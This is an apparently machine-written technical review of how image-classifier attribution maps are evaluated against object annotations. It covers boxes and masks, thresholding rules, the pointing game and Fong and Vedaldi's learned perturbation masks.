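# Scoring image-classifier explanations against object locations: from Fong and Vedaldi and Schulz et al. to the present

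## Attribution maps, object annotations and why they are compared

An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a classifier's output. Researchers usually display it as a coloured overlay on the image, and many call it a saliency map or a heatmap. The map is meant to explain a single prediction. If a classifier has labelled a photograph "locomotive", the map marks the parts of the photograph that presumably led to that label. Many methods produce such maps, and their maps often disagree. Researchers have no correct map to check them against, because the network learned its own rules from data, so they have compared the maps with human annotations of where the object is.

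### Classifiers and the maps that explain them

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes an image's pixel values and computes a class score $S_c$ for each class $c$ it can recognise. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: $P_c = \exp(S_c) / \sum_k \exp(S_k)$. Explaining $S_c$ can give a different result from explaining $P_c$. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images that a network would strongly assign to a chosen class. They used $S_c$ because $P_c$ can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall.

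An attribution method takes a network and an image, usually together with a class, and returns one importance score per input value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write this as a function $g(f, x) = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$, where $f$ is the network and $x$ has $d$ input values. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528. A handful of methods recur in almost every table of results:

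- The gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and takes its largest magnitude across the colour channels as the pixel's importance.
- Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, runs the same backward computation but drops the signal at any rectifying unit (one that passes on only positive values) where either the forward input or the backward signal is negative.
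- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the output value and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same all the way down to the pixels.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image.
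- Class activation mapping (CAM) takes a weighted sum of the channels of the last convolutional layer, with weights that exist only if the network has a global pooling layer.
- Grad-CAM forms the same kind of sum but takes each channel's weight from the average gradient of the class score, so it does not need that layer.
- Occlusion replaces one patch of the image at a time with zeros and records how far the classifier's performance falls.

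These methods can give very different numbers even when each is computed correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the one-input example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The output there is about 0.993, but the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of only about 0.034. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assign the input the full 0.993, because they measure the total change in output between the baseline and $x = 1$, while the gradient measures only the effect of a small change at $x = 1$.

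### No known true attribution

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) write in *Restricting the Flow* that "[f]or attribution, no ground truth exists". Part of the reason is that the map has to divide the credit for one network output among $d$ inputs, and, as Wang and colleagues point out, infinitely many divisions fit.

Bach and colleagues show that even a linear classifier, where every contribution is known, allows more than one attribution map for the same prediction. Suppose one pixel contributes +3 to the output and another contributes −1, so that the output is 2. One rule divides the 2 in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. Another returns +3 and −1. Both maps add up to 2, as layer-wise relevance propagation requires, but the second pixel counts in favour of the class in the first map and against it in the second. Bach and colleagues find the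 signed map more plausible, and most people would agree, but the required total does not favour either map. Explanations can disagree more in deep networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Schulz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a photograph of a locomotive. If the attribution map highlights the rails but not the engine, the map may be wrong and the network may have recognised the engine. It is also possible that the map is right and the network uses the rails, which would be sensible because locomotives seldom appear in photographs without them. We can't tell which is true by examining the map more closely.

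Two terms keep these possibilities apart. A localisation score is any measure of how well an attribution map agrees with an annotation of where the object is. Faithfulness is how far the map reflects what the classifier actually used, whether or not a human would expect it. For the locomotive there are four combinations:

| | Map marks the engine | Map marks the rails |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the engine | faithful, high localisation score | unfaithful, low localisation score |
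| Network uses the rails | unfaithful, high localisation score | faithful, low localisation score |

The localisation score depends only on whether the attribution map highlights the annotated object. Faithfulness also depends on which parts of the image the network used, and nobody knows this for an ordinary trained network.

Attribution maps are usually compared with object locations because the classifier is assumed to rely on the objects. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object. If a classifier has learned its classes from photographs with varied backgrounds, it should rely mostly on the objects, and a method whose maps keep missing them over thousands of images is probably a bad one. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about the network, not the map, and that assumption is sometimes false. Wang and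 colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map that highlighted the animal would score well on localisation but misrepresent what that network used.

Surveys still classify these scores differently. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, list overlap with an object mask among the measures of fidelity, their word for faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey object that such measures conflate faithfulness with plausibility (agreement with human annotations), because a map can match the annotation perfectly and still be unfaithful. They are right by definition, but how often maps have one without the other in practice is an empirical question, and most of the evidence dates from 2021 onwards.

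### Boxes and masks

Computer-vision researchers collected the standard object annotations to train and score systems that find objects, not to judge explanations. People who needed a reference for attribution maps used these annotations because they were already available. Each annotation is either a bounding box, which is a rectangle an annotator drew around an object, or a segmentation mask, which marks the object's pixels.

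The boxes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web, come from its annual recognition challenge. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain that each image in the classification set has one of 1,000 labels, and that annotators drew a box around every instance of that class but no other objects. For example, a photograph labelled with a breed of dog has no box for the ball beside the dog. The 50,000 validation images have 64,058 boxes. One worker drew each box, a second checked that it was tight and a third checked that every instance had one. In a trial on ten categories, with 200 images from each, 97.9% of the images had all their boxes and 99.2% of the boxes were visibly tight, so careless drawing is a minor concern. The organisers added the localisation task in 2011 to test whether algorithms had learned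 what the object itself looks like rather than its surroundings.

PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes), an older challenge, has only twenty classes but annotates all of them in every image. A researcher can therefore ask for a "horse" map and a "person" map of the same photograph and check each against its own box. The 2007 edition, which Everingham and Winn (2007) document in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, contains 9,963 images and 24,640 objects. It also fixed a rule for comparing a predicted box $B_p$ with the annotated box $B_{gt}$:

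$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B_p \cap B_{gt})}{\text{area}(B_p \cup B_{gt})}$$

Intersection over union is the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together, and a detection counts as correct if it exceeds 50%. Annotators flagged some objects as "difficult", such as those that are clearly visible but that a person could not identify without relying heavily on context. The challenge excluded flagged objects from its evaluation. A network that used the background to identify an object of this kind would be relying on context as people do.

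Only some PASCAL images have segmentation masks, because masks are laborious to draw. According to Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, segmenting an object can easily take ten times as long as drawing a box around it. COCO (Common Objects in Context) provides masks on a large scale. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, describe 2.5 million masked objects from 91 categories in 328,000 images. Drawing the masks took more than 22 hours per thousand, or some 55,000 hours in total. The team chose everyday scenes because a web search for a single object tends to return images with one large specimen in the middle. A COCO image has 7.7 annotated objects on average, against 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, so a map is less likely to hit the right object by luck.

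A box contains background even when the annotator has drawn it perfectly. The ImageNet rule asks for the smallest upright rectangle that includes all visible parts of the object, and few objects have that shape. A disc fills 79% of its box, while a fishing rod held at an angle fills very little. A fence post in front of a cow is also inside the cow's box. A locomotive's box includes the stretch of rail between its wheels, so a map that marked only that stretch would count as a correct localization of the locomotive.

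Masks remove most of this background, but some uncertainty remains about which pixels belong to the object. The PASCAL masks have a five-pixel-wide border whose pixels may belong to the object or the background, and the official evaluation ignores it. COCO annotators outlined objects with polygons, and *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) reports that some of the resulting masks cover holes in the object, and that some include whatever stands in front of the object while others exclude it. Some objects have no mask, and some groups of objects share one.

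### What a scoring protocol has to fix

The claim that method A localises better than method B is incomplete without several other details. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in general. For localisation scores, the choices below matter most, and the box test of Schulz and colleagues illustrates them.

An attribution method's score depends on both the method and the network it is applied to. Schulz and colleagues tested two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They reported results for layer-wise relevance propagation only on VGG-16, because their implementation could not handle the connections in ResNet-50 that skip layers.

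Evaluators also have to choose which images to include, because a large box is easy to hit. The object takes up 35.8% of the image in the average ImageNet category, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. Schulz and colleagues kept only images whose boxes cover less than 33% of the area, which left 11,849 of the 50,000.

The evaluation must also specify which class the map explains. When a network misclassifies an image, the box belongs to the labelled class, so a map for the predicted class would explain a decision about something the box may not contain. The evaluation must also specify whether the map explains the class score or the probability.

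Post-processing of the map can change the results considerably. Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of a late layer, so researchers must enlarge its map to the size of the image before comparing it with a box, and this blurs the map. Several methods produce negative values, which a researcher may keep, discard or turn positive. Schulz and colleagues list the plain gradient and the version of Simonyan and colleagues, which uses magnitudes, as separate methods. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient scores 0.259 and the magnitude version 0.363. Both start from the same derivatives, so the gap presumably comes from post-processing.

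Those two figures also depend on the score used, which is the share of the $n$ pixels with the highest attribution that lie in a box of $n$ pixels. Other scores use only the pixel with the highest attribution, or the total attribution inside the box, and may rank the methods differently.

A score like 0.363 is hard to interpret without trivial baselines. Schulz and colleagues ran a random map through the same test, and it scored 0.167. A random ranking puts pixels in the box in proportion to the box's size, so the admitted boxes must cover about a sixth of the image on average. Including large boxes would have raised the random map's score. Random maps are also a weak baseline. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a fixed blob at the centre of every image should comfortably beat a random map without any access to the network.

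## 2013 to 2016: boxes drawn from heatmaps and the pointing game

The first researchers to score attribution maps against object annotations mainly wanted to find objects without the large numbers of hand-drawn boxes needed to train a detector. Training a classifier takes only labels, and if its attribution map already lies on the object, a box around the bright part of the map might replace the detector's box. Computer-vision researchers call this weakly supervised localisation. It needs a rule for turning a map into a box, and the scores turned out to depend heavily on that rule. The pointing game, which dates from 2016, needs no such rule because it uses only the highest point of the map.

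### From a map to a box

Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Entrants had five guesses per image, each consisting of a class and a box. In the notation of Russakovsky and colleagues, the error over $N$ images is

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{j \le 5} \max\Big(d(c_{ij}, C_i),\ \min_k d(b_{ij}, B_{ik})\Big)$$

Here $c_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ are the class and box of guess $j$ for image $i$, $C_i$ is the correct class and $B_{ik}$ are the annotated boxes. The class term is 0 if the class is right, and the box term is 0 if the IoU exceeds 0.5; otherwise each is 1. An image counts as correct only if a single guess gets both the class and the box right.

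Simonyan and colleagues suspected that a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it to start a colour segmentation rather than drawing boxes directly around the bright pixels. They built a colour model of the object from the top 5% of pixels by attribution, and one of the background from the bottom 30%. The GraphCut algorithm then assigned every pixel to one or the other, and the box went around the largest connected piece of object. The error on the test set was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had learned from annotated boxes, and 50.0% for Simonyan and colleagues' own box-trained entry of the previous year.

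That is impressive for a by-product of a classifier, but it reveals little about the maps. The network missed the correct class on 17.7% of the validation images even with five guesses, so more than a third of the error probably came from misclassification. GraphCut could also compensate for a poor map if the object had a uniform colour.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Look and Think Twice*, removed both complications. Their subject was a "feedback network", an ordinary classifier with an extra gate behind every rectifying unit. Over 10 to 50 passes, the method adjusts the gates to raise the score of a chosen class while keeping as few of them open as possible, and then computes the gradient map. To score the result, they used a procedure that later work copied:

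1. Compute the map for the class in the image's label, whether or not the classifier would have predicted it.
2. Keep only the pixels that pass a threshold.
3. Draw the tightest upright box around the remaining pixels.
4. Compute the IoU of this box with each annotated box, and count an error if none exceeds 0.5.

On the roughly 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the feedback maps had an error of 38.8%, compared with 44.6% for a reimplementation of Simonyan and colleagues' method. Both results come from GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier. With the older AlexNet, the feedback method's error was 49.6%. Changing the network made a larger difference than changing the attribution method, which is a reason to distrust any comparison of methods tested on different networks.

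Class activation mapping came from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. If $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at a location in the last convolutional layer and $w_k^c$ is that channel's weight for class $c$, the map is

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The values in a class activation map (CAM) add up to the class score. Zhou and colleagues kept the pixels above 20% of the map's maximum and drew the box around the largest connected region. They followed the ImageNet challenge's rule of five guesses per image, so their error rates count wrong classes as well as wrong boxes. On the validation set, CAM had an error of 43.0% on a modified GoogLeNet, against 50.6% for gradient maps on the ordinary GoogLeNet. The modification removed some late layers, so the map had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. Without this change, CAM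 had an error of 49.3%, even though the unmodified network was the better classifier.

How boxes are chosen from a heatmap can make a large difference to the test-set error. CAM had an error of 42.9% with one box per predicted class. Zhou and colleagues then used the five guesses differently: a tight box and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes, and one loose box for the third. The error fell to 37.1%. This 5.8-point gain came from the same maps and was larger than CAM's initial 3.5-point lead over the 2013 entry of Simonyan and colleagues.

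A box test also needs a trivial baseline, and the early papers did not report one. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, tried a centred box covering half the image. Such a box can exceed the 0.5 IoU threshold without any attribution map. If the annotated box lies entirely inside the centred one and covers a share $a$ of the image, the IoU is $a/0.5$, which passes if $a$ is more than a quarter. If the annotated box surrounds the centred one, the IoU is $0.5/a$, which passes unless the object fills the whole frame. Many ImageNet objects are large and central enough to meet one of these conditions.

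### Three ways to set the threshold

By 2017 researchers were using three rules to decide which pixels the box must enclose. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set them side by side. For a map $M$ with no negative values and a parameter $\alpha$, the rules are:

- By value: rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and keep the pixels above $\alpha$. The 20% rule of Zhou and colleagues is of this kind, except that it only divides by the maximum and does not shift the minimum to zero.
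- By share of energy: take pixels from the highest downwards until their attribution adds up to a share $\alpha$ of the total. Cao and colleagues used 95%.
- By multiple of the mean: keep the pixels above $\alpha\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average value of the map.

The rules can give very different results for the same map. In an invented example, the object fills a 5 by 5 block of a 10 by 10 map. Four adjacent object cells have attribution 10, the other 21 object cells have 1.5, and the 75 background cells have 0.1. Thresholding by value at 0.2 keeps only the four brightest cells, so the IoU is 4/25, or 0.16, and the map fails. Thresholding at the mean, 0.79, or at an energy share of 90% keeps exactly the object and gives an IoU of 1. An energy share of 95% also includes 36 background cells, so the box covers at least 61 cells, the IoU is at most 0.41, and the map fails again.

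The best threshold differs between methods. Gradient maps are speckled, and a single stray pixel in a corner stretches the tightest box across the image, so they need a high threshold. CAM produces smooth blobs that need a lower one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, therefore tuned $\alpha$ for each method on held-out images, in steps of 0.5 from 0 to 10 times the mean. The best multiple was 5.0 for the gradient and 1.0 for CAM. With this tuning, and with the ordinary GoogLeNet for both, the gradient had a box error of 41.6% and CAM 48.1%. Zhou and colleagues had found CAM ahead, so the ranking of the two methods depended on the protocol. The reversal isn't purely due to thresholds, because other things had also changed, including the resolution of CAM's map and the removal of the class guess.

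Even careful tuning leaves the choice of rule open. Fong and Vedaldi tuned $\alpha$ separately under each rule and obtained these box errors for two of the methods:

| Rule | Gradient | Excitation backprop |
|---|---|---|
| By value | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| By share of energy | 43.9% | 38.7% |
| By multiple of the mean | 41.7% | 39.0% |

The two methods are level under the value rule, but excitation backprop leads by more than five points under the energy rule. Fong and Vedaldi's masks had the lowest error only under the value rule. A fair comparison should at least use each method's best rule as well as its best $\alpha$.

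Tuning the threshold requires annotated boxes. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, reviewed how papers after CAM had chosen their thresholds. Some kept CAM's value of 0.2, one used 0.15, one ran a grid search, and one chose by looking at a few images. Over the same period, published localization accuracy on ImageNet rose from 43.6% to 48.7%. When Choe and colleagues gave every method the same number of annotated images for tuning and the best threshold for its maps, the five most recent methods showed no major improvement over CAM. Later box scores avoid relying on a single threshold by covering many.

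Choe and colleagues also proved that for some images no threshold can separate the object from the background, even if the map gives the exact probability of the class at every patch. Photographs of ducks usually contain more water than feet, so a patch of water may be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing a foot. In that case, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

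Box fitting remains in use. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) applies it to classifiers of radar images, with a threshold of 45% of the maximum. At 30% the box included too much background, and above 45% it cut off part of the object, but the best setting varied from image to image. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) instead starts with the annotated ImageNet boxes, fills them in, and projects them onto the coarse grid on which the network computes its local predictions.

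### The pointing game

Checking only where the map is highest avoids the trouble of fitting a box. Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, had already done something similar for a network trained on image labels alone. They counted a location as correct if the maximum of the class's score map fell inside a box of that class, with a tolerance of 18 pixels. They then ranked the locations by confidence and computed average precision, so the final score also depended on how well the network detected whether the object was present. On PASCAL VOC 2012 the network scored 74.5%, against 50.9% when they kept its confidence values but always pointed at the centre of the image. They also found that the network recognised baseball bats well but located them badly, and inferred that it was relying on the baseball field.

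Zhang and colleagues made this into a test of attribution methods and named it the pointing game. The evaluator picks a class that is present in the image, such as "horse" in a photograph of a horse and rider, and asks the method for that class's map. This is the cue. If the highest point of the map lies on any annotated horse, it is a hit; otherwise it is a miss. For each class,

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{Hits}}{\#\text{Hits} + \#\text{Misses}}$$

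and the final score is the average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as "person". Because the evaluator supplies the class, the classifier's own mistakes do not enter directly. There is no threshold to tune either, although some post-processing remains. Zhang and colleagues blurred the speckled maps slightly, which raised their scores, and chose the layer for their own method on held-out images.

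They ran the game on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07), with boxes as the target, and on 40,137 validation images of COCO, with masks. They widened each target by 15 pixels on every side because CAM's map is only 7 cells across on the shorter side of the image, too coarse to place its peak precisely. This margin matters most for small objects. For example, a 30-by-30-pixel object becomes a 60-by-60-pixel target, with four times the area.

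Large objects make the game too easy. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported a baseline that always points at the centre of the image, and added a second score for a difficult subset. An image belongs to the difficult subset for a class if the boxes or masks of that class cover less than a quarter of the image in total and at least one other class is present. The centre baseline hits 69.5% of the time on the full VOC07 set, so a method that scores 70% there is barely better than always pointing at the centre. The baseline's hit rate falls to 42.6% on the difficult subset of VOC07. On COCO, it is 27.7% on the full set and 19.4% on the difficult subset.

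The method that Zhang and colleagues were promoting, excitation backprop, treats attribution as a random walk down through the network from the class output. At each step, the walk moves from unit $i$ to a unit $j$ in the layer below with probability

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{a_j w_{ji}}{\sum_k a_k w_{ki}}$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{ji}$ is its weight into unit $i$, and the sum includes only connections with positive weights. The map records how likely the walk is to reach each location. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the "elephant" map also marks the zebra, because many units support both animals. The contrastive version corrects for this. It creates an artificial "not elephant" output by reversing the signs of the elephant output's weights, subtracts that output's map from the original and keeps what is positive.

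The table gives GoogLeNet's results for all images before the slash and for the difficult subset after it. "Deconvolution" is a backward pass that drops negative signals at the rectifying units. The last column gives the tuned box errors on ImageNet from the same paper.

| Method | VOC07 pointing (%) | COCO pointing (%) | ImageNet box error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 / 42.6 | 27.7 / 19.4 | – |
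| Gradient | 79.3 / 61.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 | 41.6 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 / 49.4 | 35.7 / 27.9 | 41.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 / 50.2 | 40.2 / 32.7 | 57.8 |
| CAM | 80.8 / 61.9 | 41.6 / 35.0 | 48.1 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 / 60.4 | 43.6 / 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 / 72.3 | 53.8 / 48.3 | 57.0 |

Contrastive excitation backprop clearly performs best in the pointing game. Its lead on VOC07 over the baseline of pointing at the image centre grows from 15.6 points on all images to 29.7 on the difficult ones, as one would hope if it separates neighbouring objects. Some other methods gain little or nothing over this baseline. With CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on VOC07, slightly worse than pointing at the centre. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also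 reports "surprisingly high accuracy" for the centre on ImageNet, and generalises the game by first thresholding the map to keep a chosen share of its energy.

A miss is harder to interpret than these percentages suggest. Zhang and colleagues show a map for "sink" that peaks on the tap and one for "skis" that peaks on the ski poles, and they attribute both to objects that usually appear together. As with the locomotive and its rails, the map may be right about the classifier. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) raises this objection and adds that such misses may be the most informative cases. It still defends the game as a minimum requirement, arguing that existing methods score well because the classifier relies largely on the objects, so a new method should find them too. The defence is sensible but somewhat circular, because a method that highlighted objects regardless of what the network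 used would also score well.

The pointing game also ignores everything in a heatmap except its peak. *CAMERAS* (2021) suggests that the crudeness of early maps influenced the choice of such a lenient score, and calls for measures that account for finer detail. Some methods do not produce a peak for the game to score. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) has to add up masks of four sizes and blur the sum to get one.

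### Why the two tests disagree

Contrastive excitation backprop has the best pointing scores in the table but nearly the worst box error, 57.0%. The non-contrastive version has the lowest box error, 38.7%, but its pointing score on VOC07 is no better than the plain gradient's.

To score a hit in the pointing game, a map needs only one point on the right object, and the hard part is avoiding the other objects in a crowded scene. To pass the box test, it has to cover most of the object's extent. If a map marks only a dog's head, and the head takes up a fifth of the dog's box, the map scores a hit, but its box has an IoU of 0.2 and fails. Zhang and colleagues' explanation for their result is that the subtraction usually leaves only the most distinctive part of the object. The best threshold for the contrastive maps was zero times the mean, the lowest value in the search, and even that could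 not recover the rest of the object. Contrast also helps less on ImageNet, where the test concerns the dominant object in each photograph.

The subtraction also improves pointing with other methods. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to deconvolution, accuracy on the difficult VOC07 images rose from 49.4% to 67.7%. They present one version of excitation backprop as suited to picking an object out of a crowd and the other to covering a dominant object. That is good advice for finding objects. For explaining a classifier, either version is a reasonable choice, depending on the question. The plain map shows what supports "elephant", while the contrastive map shows what supports "elephant" more than "not elephant".

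## 2017: Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks and how they were tested

The two versions of excitation backprop show that readers must know what a bright pixel means before they can judge whether it is in the right place. Fong and Vedaldi defined this meaning before choosing an algorithm. They said a region matters if a specified change to it alters the classifier's output, and their method searches each image for the smallest such region. They scored the resulting masks with boxes and the pointing game, and also devised tests that don't require annotated objects.

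### Explanations as predictions

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier responds to certain inputs, such as "rotating the picture does not change the output." Rotating many images and counting how often the output changes gives the rule's error rate, which measures its faithfulness. This test doesn't require a correct attribution map, because the rule is checked against the classifier's own outputs. A rule should also be informative. If it holds for rotations of up to 30 degrees, it also holds for 10 degrees, while a rule about rotations of zero degrees is true but uninformative. They therefore prefer the largest angle for which the rule holds, and they later prefer the smallest mask for the same reason.

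A gradient map also makes a prediction in this sense. For an image $x$ close to the original $x_0$, it predicts

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \langle \nabla f(x_0),\, x - x_0 \rangle$$

For a linear classifier, $f(x) = \langle w, x \rangle + b$, the prediction is exact, but the gradient is $w$ for every image. The map is therefore the same for a locomotive and an empty field, and can't show what matters in either. The formula also covers arbitrary changes to the pixel values, whereas readers of an attribution map usually want to know what would happen if part of that image were missing.

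The remedy is to multiply the image by a mask $m$ and differentiate with respect to the mask at $m = 1$ everywhere. This gives $\nabla f(x_0) \odot x_0$, the gradient times the image, pixel by pixel. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 1 and 0, and a linear classifier gives each a weight of 3. The gradient is 3 for both pixels, but the mask derivative is 3 for the first and 0 for the second. If deleting a pixel means setting it to zero, the mask derivative is correct, because deleting the first pixel lowers the score by 3 and deleting the second leaves it unchanged.

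But the answer depends on what "deleting" means. If it means replacing a pixel with mid-grey, 0.5, deleting the first pixel lowers the score by 1.5 and deleting the second raises it by 1.5. Neither answer is wrong, because they describe different changes to the image. An attribution map is therefore hard to interpret unless its maker says which change it describes.

### The deletion and preservation games

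For real photographs, Fong and Vedaldi wanted deletions that resemble something a camera might produce. Their mask has a value $m(u)$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel $u$, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. They considered three replacements:

- **Constant:** $m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\mu_0$, where $\mu_0$ is an average colour.
- **Noise:** $m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\eta(u)$, where $\eta(u)$ is Gaussian noise drawn separately for each pixel.
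- **Blur:** a Gaussian blur whose width at pixel $u$ is $\sigma_0(1 - m(u))$, with $\sigma_0 = 10$.

The paper's blur formula has $\sigma_0 m(u)$ instead, which would blur the pixels to be kept and leave the others sharp. This is presumably a slip, since it contradicts the other two formulas, and *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* has $1 - m(u)$. Papers also differ on whether a mask value of 1 means "keep" or "delete". Sarpong and Commey restate the method with a penalty on the size of the mask itself, which makes sense only if 1 means "delete".

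None of the three replacements is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green patch may count as evidence for grass, and so for giraffes, while blur removes little from a seashore or mountain range, which has few fine details. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2020) objects that all three often produce unrealistic images unlike those in the training data. The best choice also depends on the network. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), plain coloured backgrounds worked for a ResNet, but a vision transformer often associated them with specific classes, so the experimenters used a blurred background for it instead.

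With the replacement fixed, the "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that destroys the class score:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m\ \lambda \|1 - m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

Here $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the altered image, $f_c$ is the classifier's output for class $c$, and $\|1 - m\|_1$ adds up the amount deleted over all pixels. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest part of the image that is enough to keep the score:

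$$m^* = \arg\min_m\ \lambda \|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The two games can give very different regions when an image contains the same evidence twice. Dabkowski and Gal show this with a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region contains part of one seal's face, including its whiskers, and the classifier is more than 90% confident from that region alone. The smallest destroying region is much larger, because the classifier could still recognize the class from any seal left visible. The reverse happens if a classifier needs two features together, say a rail and a wheel. Deleting either one then destroys the score, but preserving the score requires both. So a small deletion mask does not imply that the rest of the image was irrelevant.

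Fong and Vedaldi mostly used the deletion game. They explain in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* that an image always contains some evidence that a mask can delete. But if the classifier barely recognises the object, a preservation mask may be unable to raise the score without introducing something artificial.

Their $f_c$ is usually the softmax probability, so a mask can also succeed by making some other class more likely. For the other methods, they followed convention and explained the class score before the softmax, so their comparisons vary the output being explained as well as the method.

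### Artefacts and the final objective

Fong and Vedaldi solve for the mask by gradient descent, repeatedly computing how the objective changes with each mask value and adjusting the mask slightly. Applied directly to the deletion objective, this finds masks that lower the class probability without deleting the evidence for the class. In one photograph, the probability of "espresso" fell from 0.996 to zero after the mask added fine swirls along the rim of the cup. In another, "maypole" fell from 0.957 to zero although the pole was still there, because the mask had put sharp marks in the sky. Such masks show that the network is fragile, but not what it relies on in ordinary photographs.

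Later experiments measured how easily this happens. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) took 1,000 ImageNet images and optimised a mask for each to produce the class with the lowest predicted probability. Without any safeguard, they succeeded on every image with all four networks. They had made the task easy by dropping the sparsity penalty and giving each colour channel its own mask, but the target classes were not in the pictures. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), unconstrained optimisation made four older networks predict the target class from an entirely black input in 93% to 98% of cases, and a newer vision transformer in 99.5%.

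Fong and Vedaldi suppressed the artefacts by restricting which masks the search could find. Their final objective is

$$\min_m\ \lambda_1 \|1 - m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau); M))\big]$$

where $M$ is an enlarged and smoothed version of $m$.

The sparsity term, $\lambda_1\|1-m\|_1$, comes from the original deletion game. The default mask has 28 by 28 cells and $\lambda_1$ is 0.0001, so deleting a cell is worthwhile if it lowers the class probability by more than 0.0001. The penalty for deleting all 784 cells is only about 0.08, so the other terms have to provide much of the limit on the mask.

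The total-variation term adds up the differences between neighbouring cells, each raised to the power $\beta$. With the default $\beta = 3$, a jump from 0 to 1 between two cells adds $1^3 = 1$ to the sum, before multiplication by $\lambda_2 = 0.01$. The same change spread over four equal steps adds $4 \times (1/4)^3 = 1/16$. The term therefore penalises swirls and speckles heavily, but it also penalises a crisp outline around a real object.

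Jitter makes the search less dependent on exact pixel positions. At each step, the method shifts the image by a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ averages over these shifts, so an artefact that works only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels is no longer useful.

The low-resolution mask can't form fine patterns, because the method enlarges each cell to 8 by 8 pixels to cover a 224-by-224 image, then blurs the result with a width of 5 pixels. This prevents patterns such as a swirl on the rim of a cup, but it also prevents the mask from outlining thin objects such as a fishing rod.

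Each search takes 300 steps and starts from a blurred disc at the centre of the image, with the smallest radius that suppresses the class by 99%. Fong and Vedaldi found that this worked better than starting from a uniform or random mask. It also gives the method an advantage on any photograph with the object in the middle, which matters when its scores are compared with those of a fixed central box.

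Wagner and colleagues object that these safeguards need hand-tuned settings and produce coarse maps. Their alternative lets a unit in the network respond to the altered image no more strongly than it did to the original, which cut the rate of invented classes from 100% to at most 0.2% without any smoothing. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, observe that the 2017 masks consistently form one connected blob, even when an image contains several objects of the class, and that some miss the object completely. They suspect that the trade-off between the sparsity and smoothness terms is the cause, and their successor method holds the mask's area fixed instead.

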